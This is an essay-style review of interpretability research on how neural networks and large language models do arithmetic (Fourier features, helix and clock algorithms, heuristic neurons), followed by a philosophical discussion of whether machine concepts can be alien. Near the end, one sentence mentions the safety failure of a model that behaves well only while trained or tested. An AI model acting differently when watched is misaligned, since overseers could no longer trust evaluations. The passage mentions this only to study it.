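Drawing a letter took 50 steps, and the arithmetic happened early. At various steps, the researchers replaced the partly finished picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. In the early steps the network could change it to the right letter, but from step 20 on it never did. The neurons' inputs lost their circular arrangement at about the same time. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the point at which this arrangement disappeared fastest predicted when correction would fail, with an R² of 0.84.

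### Ordinary sums in a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is a chunk of text with its own embedding, and in some models a whole number such as 108 is one token. Ordinary addition has no modulus, so its answers never wrap around, and the simplest reason for a network to use waves does not apply.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They had trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. A wave's period is the number of steps after which it repeats. The strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and there were also much longer waves.

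For 15 + 93, the long waves give similarly high scores to numbers near 108. Each short wave gives high scores to numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by its period, so a wave of period 10 scores 98, 108 and 118 equally. Only 108 scores highly on both. This resembles the approximate remainder method that McCracken and colleagues proposed for modular addition, but it also estimates the size of the answer.

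Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after each type of filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit the explanation. Without long waves in the neuron layers, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6.

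The waves came from the earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on sums alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy, showed no strong short waves and was often off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% when trained the same way, but 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from a text-trained model and held fixed. In modular addition, training on the addition table alone is enough to produce waves, probably because estimating size gets a network close to the right answer only in ordinary addition.

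Zhou and colleagues could study only the mistakes of models whose weights are private. Every wrong answer by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of ten. This is weak evidence that these models use waves to add, since a person who forgets to carry a one is also off by ten.

### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with six to eight billion weights each that had received no extra training on sums. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

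They describe a model's internal values for a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so they call this line with four circles a generalised helix.

To test the helix formula, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and overwrote the internal values for that number. Using the real values for the right number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Using the values from the formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and using only the nine directions along which the values vary most raised it by 6.13. The formula did worse on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real values. The nine directions did better than the formula on this task, so the helix misses something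 that the model uses there.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Since the neurons of a pizza network also produce waves in a + b, their evidence shows that the models add on circles but does not show which method they use. They add that the clock may be one of several methods, because the helix for a + b explains Llama less well than the other two models.

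### A bag of rough rules

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied how individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 handle all four basic arithmetic operations.

When Llama3-8B solves 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron is enough to produce 158, but the small increases add up to give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise every answer.

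The researchers first found the attention heads and neuron layers that arithmetic depends on, which accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They then sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule, and 91% fitted at least one. The test was fairly loose, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60%. The researchers also chose the rule types by eye, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

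Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which their rule applied. Accuracy usually fell less on other prompts. The prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score by less.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 8 follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave of period 10. The activity of a neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 can be the crest of a long wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features exist but regard them as a partial view. The two accounts mainly disagree about whether the neurons' contributions are organised or unrelated.

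### Months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found evidence of such organisation in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It doesn't use a clock with twelve marks, although the question is addition modulo 12 and the model's internal values for the months lie on a circle.

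To show this, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in a model's internal values where swapping the values between two prompts also swaps the answer. At layer 18, they copied the values from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. For "six months after August", the predicted sum was 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and never named a month. When the researchers ran this test on month questions the model had answered wrongly, they found that it had still computed the right sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", it had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

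In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. The drop to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its group's circle, and the neuron's activity sets the arrow's length. When the model calculates the time four hours after 18:00, the arrows in the period-5 group add up to an arrow pointing to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-2 group contains only two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without these two neurons, the model shifted probability from the right answer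 to its neighbours.

Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, and in about 17 of the 28 neurons, the two sums respond to different parts of a calendar question. In one period-5 neuron, for example, one sum responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this neuron follows a rough rule like those Nikankin and colleagues catalogued. But it also multiplies a periodic function of one number by a periodic function of the other, as the clock algorithm requires, and its group of neurons computes a remainder.

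So for addition in this layer, the two readings describe different parts of one mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* doesn't resolve the question for other operations. About 45% of the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for each operation were unique to it, and the helix fits multiplication poorly, so loosely connected rules may still describe those operations better.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a paper on what it means for an AI system to understand something, also treats the 28 neurons as parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together determine the answer. It calls their algorithm "truly general and reliable", which is an overstatement because the model answered only 82% of month questions correctly even with offsets of twelve or less, and it could not do explicit sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues warn that other models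 may work differently.

### Models that write one digit at a time

GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have single tokens for numbers into the hundreds, which makes them easier to study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used only a Llama model for its arithmetic tests, partly because Qwen2.5-7B splits most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark had pointed out that a model which reads each digit separately must take further steps to combine them.

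In *Beyond the Readout* (October 2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues studied a model of this type, Gemma4-12B-it, which Google released the same year. They gave it additions and subtractions as text and as images. Using Feucht and colleagues' search method, they found that 22 of the 3,840 directions at layer 43 of 48 carry the answer. Replacing the values along these directions with those from another problem made the model write that problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

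They then kept only the 11 directions that lay closest to waves. These recovered 23% of the effect in Gemma, against 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The rest of the answer has a structure, but it doesn't match a named method. Nine of the 22 directions feed the scores for the digit that the model is about to write, and the other 13 have almost no effect on it. Suppose the answer is 52, and the researchers replace the values along the 13 directions with those from a sum that equals 57. The model still writes 5 first, but in 77.6% of such tests its next digit came from the substituted number. The model therefore holds the whole answer before it writes the first digit. Juan and colleagues found the same division in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

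The network uses different directions for typed sums and pictures of sums. Directions found for one kind of input recovered 53% of the effect when the researchers reused them for the other, and 91% after a single rotation and rescaling. The two kinds of input therefore share a geometry in different coordinates, much as small addition networks use the same formula with different frequencies.

The 23% figure applies near the end of the model, where the answer is ready for output. Earlier layers of Gemma could still add with waves, and later layers could then store the result in another form.

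### How much the named methods explain

The table collects the most direct measurements for adding two numbers.

| Model | What researchers kept or substituted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Helix formula for the first number (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | 86% of the effect of the real values |
| GPT-J | Wave formulas for the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
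| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 periodic neurons in layer 18, other layers unchanged (Feucht and colleagues) | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer directions closest to waves (Juan and colleagues) | 84% of the effect of all answer directions |
| Gemma4-12B-it | Answer directions closest to waves (Juan and colleagues) | 23% of the effect of all answer directions |

These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be added up or ranked. They support the view that waves describe short additions in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B well, but describe how Gemma 4 holds its answers poorly. None of them measures the share due to the clock or pizza algorithm, because nobody in these studies isolated the step that separates the two. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also states that a unified account of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

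The measurements also cover a narrow part of what large models do with numbers. The sums in the table involve numbers no larger than 100, and the models answered without writing out any working. Juan and colleagues switched off Gemma's thinking mode to ensure this. A model that writes out a long multiplication may use the same circles for each small sum, but these experiments don't test how it chooses the steps or keeps track of them.

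## Does a computation stop being alien once it has a name?

Researchers have named at least six methods they found in small trained networks. All six draw on mathematics older than the networks, and four of the names have since changed or become less accepted.

| Name | Introduced by | Older mathematics | Later history of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier multiplication, later the clock | Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Angle-addition identities, Fourier transform | Zhong and colleagues renamed it in 2023. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does not occur in practice, but Kim and colleagues found it in a diffusion model in 2026. |
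| Pizza | Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Identities for adding two cosines or two sines | McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2025 that the pizza and the clock are one algorithm. |
| Group composition via representations | Chughtai and colleagues, 2023 | Representation theory | Stander and colleagues disputed it in 2024. Wu and colleagues kept the representations but not the matrix multiplication. |
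| Cosets | Stander and colleagues, 2024 | Subgroups and cosets | Wu and colleagues merged it with representations in the same year, as ρ-set circuits. |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | McCracken and colleagues, 2025 | Chinese Remainder Theorem | Unchanged, but its definition of a coset is so broad that the theory is hard to test. |
| Discrete-log clock | Nguyen, 2026 | Discrete logarithms | Unchanged, but Nguyen did not test whether the network uses a clock or a pizza. |

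The table can be used to argue that these methods are no longer alien. Researchers did not foresee what training would produce, but when they examined the networks, they could restate what they found in textbook mathematics, some of it taught in school. Anyone with a pocket calculator can now add 5 and 4 modulo 7 using the Clock or Pizza algorithm. The methods seemed strange because of what people knew at the time, and they stopped seeming strange as people learned more. If that happened six times, it will probably happen with the next unfamiliar method too.

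Representations and the discrete-log clock support this argument less well than the pizza and the cosets, because people had suggested their mathematics before anyone found the methods in a trained network.

A name alone does very little. If Furuta and colleagues had invented a word in 2024 for the even spread of frequencies in their multiplication networks, nobody would have understood those networks any better. Nguyen's reordering of the numbers, which came with a name, did help. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) similarly argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that a new word lets people refer to a concept concisely without necessarily understanding it. The question is therefore whether there is always a description people can follow, and there are several reasons to doubt that six small cases can settle it.

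### Tasks with known structure

The researchers chose tasks that mathematicians already understood, with tables small enough to check every entry. Waves are the natural coordinates for addition modulo p, so analysts already had a theoretical reason to apply a Fourier transform to networks trained on it. Some networks also dropped out later. Gromov's networks never learned a³ + ab² + b, so they contained no general method to explain, and Zhong and colleagues left about two thirds of their successful one-layer transformers out of their main plots. All six named algorithms come from successful cases, and nobody has counted how many attempts failed.

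Knowing the task did not tell researchers what method a network would use. Number theorists had understood modular addition for centuries, but researchers had to take measurements to discover the two patterns produced by networks with different kinds of attention. The known mathematical structure also made mistakes easier to catch. For example, Wu and colleagues showed that evidence for cosets was weak by using a group known to have no useful ones.

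Some discoveries in small networks have carried over to models that nobody designed to be easy to study. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, which helps the model predict repeated text. Nanda said on AXRP that he and others at Anthropic found this circuit in two-layer models without neurons, and then in every transformer they examined, the largest of which had about 13 billion weights. He said the evidence was much stronger for the small models than for the large ones.

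This reply shows that individual findings can carry over to large models, but not that an entire large model consists of such findings. Even for short additions, the part of the answer that matches waves accounts for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but less than a quarter in Gemma 4.

### Fields without a textbook

Chughtai and colleagues could draw on a developed theory of group representations, but an analyst of a network that plays Go or diagnoses disease may have nothing comparable. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and according to the paper, people have yet to understand the general concept behind it.

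The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe a more extreme possibility in a thought experiment from *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. People in some community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system analyzes medical records, weather data and traffic records, and identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of one decisive factor. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. It might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle to work out what sort of thing it was. Cappelen and Dever claim only that such a case is possible.

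People can respond by extending their vocabulary, and there is some evidence that this works. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues call these concepts "alien, but learnable". All four players had held a world title in some form of chess, so the study shows that a few exceptional people could learn the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues think that, in general, a new word is useful when its concept is just beyond what its users already understand, as the chess concepts were for these champions.

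They also tried coining words directly, by adding a new word to a language model and training only that word's embedding. In one test, they wanted a word for varied answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would have found a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

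Another word was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusively. Asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused to give a recipe. Gemma gave its answers to the two kinds of request average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. That gap is small, and the part of Gemma's concept that the experiment revealed can be described in ordinary words, since Gemma scores rich language higher and refusals lower.

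A follow-up gives better evidence that some concepts in language models are unlike ours. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words in plain language, then replaced each word in a prompt with its explanation to see whether the effect was the same. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but make the model behave similarly. A person can list and use these synonyms without seeing why they work.

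None of these words describes a computation. A word that makes Gemma write longer answers doesn't explain how the network keeps track of length. The names in the table refer to sequences of steps, so a person can carry out the steps.

Hewitt and colleagues also concede that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in existing words, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Their objection is that this would be impractical, like having to explain what a house is every time you mentioned one and never being able to form words such as "courthouse". On this view, missing mathematics makes a computation harder to discuss but does not put it permanently out of reach.

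### Names that came too early

The name "group composition via representations" came with a claim that the networks multiply matrices. If Wu and colleagues are right that they don't, the name only made the computation seem familiar in 2023. Similarly, the clock described the scores of several networks well, but researchers still disagree about how the neurons in Model B, the standard example, produce those scores.

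Hewitt and colleagues see this as a general risk, because researchers like to find recognisable things in networks. They discuss a unit in an OpenAI language model called the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They recommend giving such a unit a new label, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways still to be discovered. By that standard, "pizza" is a better name than "clock" because, unlike "pizza", "clock" suggests a familiar way of adding numbers, by moving a hand, that the network doesn't use.

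Every correction so far has replaced one familiar description with another. Stander and colleagues replaced an explanation based on matrices with one based on cosets, Wu and colleagues combined the two, and Yip and colleagues explained the neurons in the pizza algorithm as approximating an integral. No one concluded in any of these cases that the method was beyond description. Even the early names that were wrong were useful, because they were specific enough for other people to test.

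This is a fair defence of the research, but it changes what the table can show. A familiar name is evidence that someone found a familiar formula that fits, but it doesn't establish that the network computes that formula. A computation should therefore be called "no longer alien" only after the explanation has survived attempts to disprove it, which took about two years for some of these names.

### Following a method and thinking in it

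A reader can check each step of the pizza algorithm and still not see why the midpoint between two numbers on a circle gives their sum. The network uses hundreds of neurons on several circles at once, and no person adds that way. Someone who takes "alien" to mean "unlike us" could say that the method is as alien as ever and that people have only learned to describe it.

Cappelen and Dever discuss closing this gap through what they call integration, in which people start using an AI system's category instead of translating it into existing terms. In the easy, deferential form, people stipulate that a new word applies to whatever the system sorts into that category. They can then use the word in sentences, but they still need the system to identify what it applies to. The grandmasters did something more demanding, since they learned to use AlphaZero's ideas in their own play.

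The strongest answer to this objection is that it is too demanding. A pocket calculator adds in binary with logic gates. Hardly anyone thinks that way, but few people call a calculator alien, because engineers can predict its output for any input, build another one and repair it. Researchers can do nearly the same with the small networks. Gromov wrote down weights that add without any training, and Zhong and colleagues correctly predicted that a wide enough transformer could learn the pizza algorithm.

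An algorithm also becomes more familiar with use. Nanda took weeks to work out the clock, but soon afterwards found it obvious. This is one person's report about a method made of school trigonometry, so it is weak evidence of how people would come to feel about a method with thousands of unrelated parts.

### Could anything lie beyond our concepts?

The objections so far leave open whether a concept could be permanently inaccessible to people. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asked what could show that someone has concepts wholly unlike ours. He linked having a set of concepts to having a language, so a wholly alien set of concepts would mean a language that nobody could translate. People would then need some reason other than translation to think that it is a language at all.

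Davidson considers two accounts of what makes something a language. On the first, a language is whatever organises the world or our experience of it. He points out that you can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. To organise anything, a language has to pick out separate objects or events, and a language that does this will be very like our own. On the second, a language is whatever fits the evidence. Davidson argues that this only means its sentences are largely true, so an alien language would be one that is largely true but untranslatable.

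Donald Davidson argues that nobody understands truth in a language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that a theory of truth for German, written in English, must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of each statement translates the sentence quoted in the first half, so the theory cannot be built without translating.

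Davidson then turns to languages that people can only partly translate. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is a different type of sailing boat. You will probably decide that he uses the word differently, because he is unlikely to have misjudged a boat in plain view. All interpretation assumes in this way that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. He does accept small gaps, such as a word in one language that no phrase in another matches, provided that the two languages have enough in common for people to notice the gap.

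In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel attacks the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes the core of his realism as the idea that we live in a world that transcends our minds. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out Nagel's argument. Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never grasp certain truths that other adults understand. Similarly, there could be beings whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass those people's, and they might understand things that we never could.

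Edward thinks that Nagel has not refuted Davidson, because Nagel shows why the opposite view is intuitive but does not answer the argument from Tarski. In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign when the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow and, as tests show, never will in games this complicated. Yet the child already understands every concept in the explanation, such as kings and moves. So every truth might be translatable into our language, as Davidson holds, even if we could not understand some of the translations, as Nagel suspects.

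Davidson was writing about speakers with beliefs, so his argument may not apply to machines. Cappelen and Dever doubt that it does, for two reasons. An AI system might sort things into categories that match none of ours, so that translation would produce nothing. Or it might have no beliefs, desires or knowledge for an interpreter to work with. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that Davidson would then say whatever such a system does cannot count as a language. That reply rules out alien concepts by definition, and people would still have to find out what the system was computing.

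An interpreter of a network can also use evidence that Davidson ruled out. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares his approach with the philosopher David Lewis's. Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may start from all the physical facts about a person, including what happens inside them. For a network, these facts include its weights and internal values, so researchers who reverse-engineer networks are closer to Lewis's approach.

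The weights of a small arithmetic network are a complete description of what it does, in terms of multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. This is school mathematics, available before any analysis begins, so Davidson's worry about untranslatable languages doesn't arise. Yet Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody regards access to these exact operations as understanding. Edward's chess example describes the difficulty better than Davidson's worry. Someone who reads out the weights of a large language model has every word needed for the explanation and is in the same position as the child in that example.

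Analysis adds a shorter explanation of what a network does. A few lines of trigonometry can replace the weights of a network trained on modular addition, with only a small loss of accuracy. A short explanation may not exist for every network. One that has memorised a table of random answers has no method shorter than the table, but few people would call looking up answers in a table alien. It would be troubling if a network answered new questions correctly by a method whose shortest accurate description was too long for anyone to follow. No network whose method researchers have named is known to be like that.

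### How far reverse engineering can reach

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the possibility of alien concepts the central question for the whole field. It defines these as concepts that matter to a model's computation but that nobody could effectively translate into human terms. It then states strong and weak versions of its Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

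The paper gives no argument for either version and does not define the class of complexity. It asks philosophers and computer scientists to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it. It also says that if the weak version is false, researchers should consider changing direction. Interpretability research therefore depends on a conjecture that theorists in the field regard as unproven. The six named methods are consistent with the conjecture, but they come from networks far simpler than the intelligences it concerns.

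The paper suggests measuring "most" in the weak version by the variance that an explanation accounts for. But a wrong formula can account for three quarters of the variance, as happened with the clock and pizza formulas.

Hewitt and colleagues are more pessimistic about complete reverse engineering. They reject the view that an exhaustive map of a model's circuits would solve the problem, because the method does not scale well to larger models with more circuits. They add that even a complete map might not be enough, since biologists have mapped every connection between the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* without gaining a meaningful understanding of the animal. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher can read every value inside a running network, while a wiring diagram does not record what the nerve cells are doing. Hewitt and colleagues want explanations at a middle level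 of detail, between individual circuits and outward behaviour, and note that a description of a model's atoms would be absurdly detailed.

By 2026, the field had not agreed on a goal. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including "ambitious interpretability", which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and "pragmatic interpretability", which aims at interventions that make models safer on specific tasks. They warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most for safety, such as a model that behaves well only while being trained or tested.

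Nanda had been more hopeful on AXRP in early 2023. He thought people might one day fully reverse-engineer a leading model, most likely if AI systems somewhat below human level did much of the work, so that labour mattered less. But an AI system's explanation of another model could be accurate and still too long or intricate for a person to follow. People could check such an explanation without understanding it. Wu and colleagues' method already allows this on a small scale. It turns an explanation of a group network into a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which holds whether or not anyone understands the explanation.
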